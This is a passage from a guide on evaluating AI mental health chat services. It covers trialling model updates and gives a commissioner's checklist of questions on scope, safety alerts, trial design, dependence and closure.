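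Once a new model has passed its tests, the provider could randomly assign new patients to the old or the new version for a few weeks and compare alerts, drop-out and symptoms between the two groups. The provider should repeat the full trial if the new version gives different treatment or serves different people, but it doesn't need to do this for every minor update.

### A commissioner's checklist

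A commissioner can ask any provider these questions and request supporting documents. A provider that can't say who answers its alerts, or what would make it pause the service, isn't ready to take patients, however good its trial results are.

| Question | What to ask for |
|---|---|
| Whom is the service for, and what may it not do? | The scope statement, and a count of requests outside it |
| How did it behave over a full course, with its memory switched on? | Results of multi-session simulations, including the failures |
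| How often did the automated judge miss harm? | Clinicians' own ratings of conversations with this system |
| What did the trial compare it with? | A comparison close to what local patients would otherwise get |
| When did the researchers choose the main outcome and the number of participants? | A plan dated before the trial began |
| What happened to dependence and time with other people? | Results at the end and several months later |
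| Who answers an alert at three on a Sunday morning? | The rota, and times from an unannounced drill |
| What would make the provider pause the service? | Written thresholds, and the name of the person who decides |
| What happens when the underlying model changes? | The version in use, and test results for that version |
| How do users leave, and what if the provider closes? | The discharge plan, and proof of money set aside for closing support |
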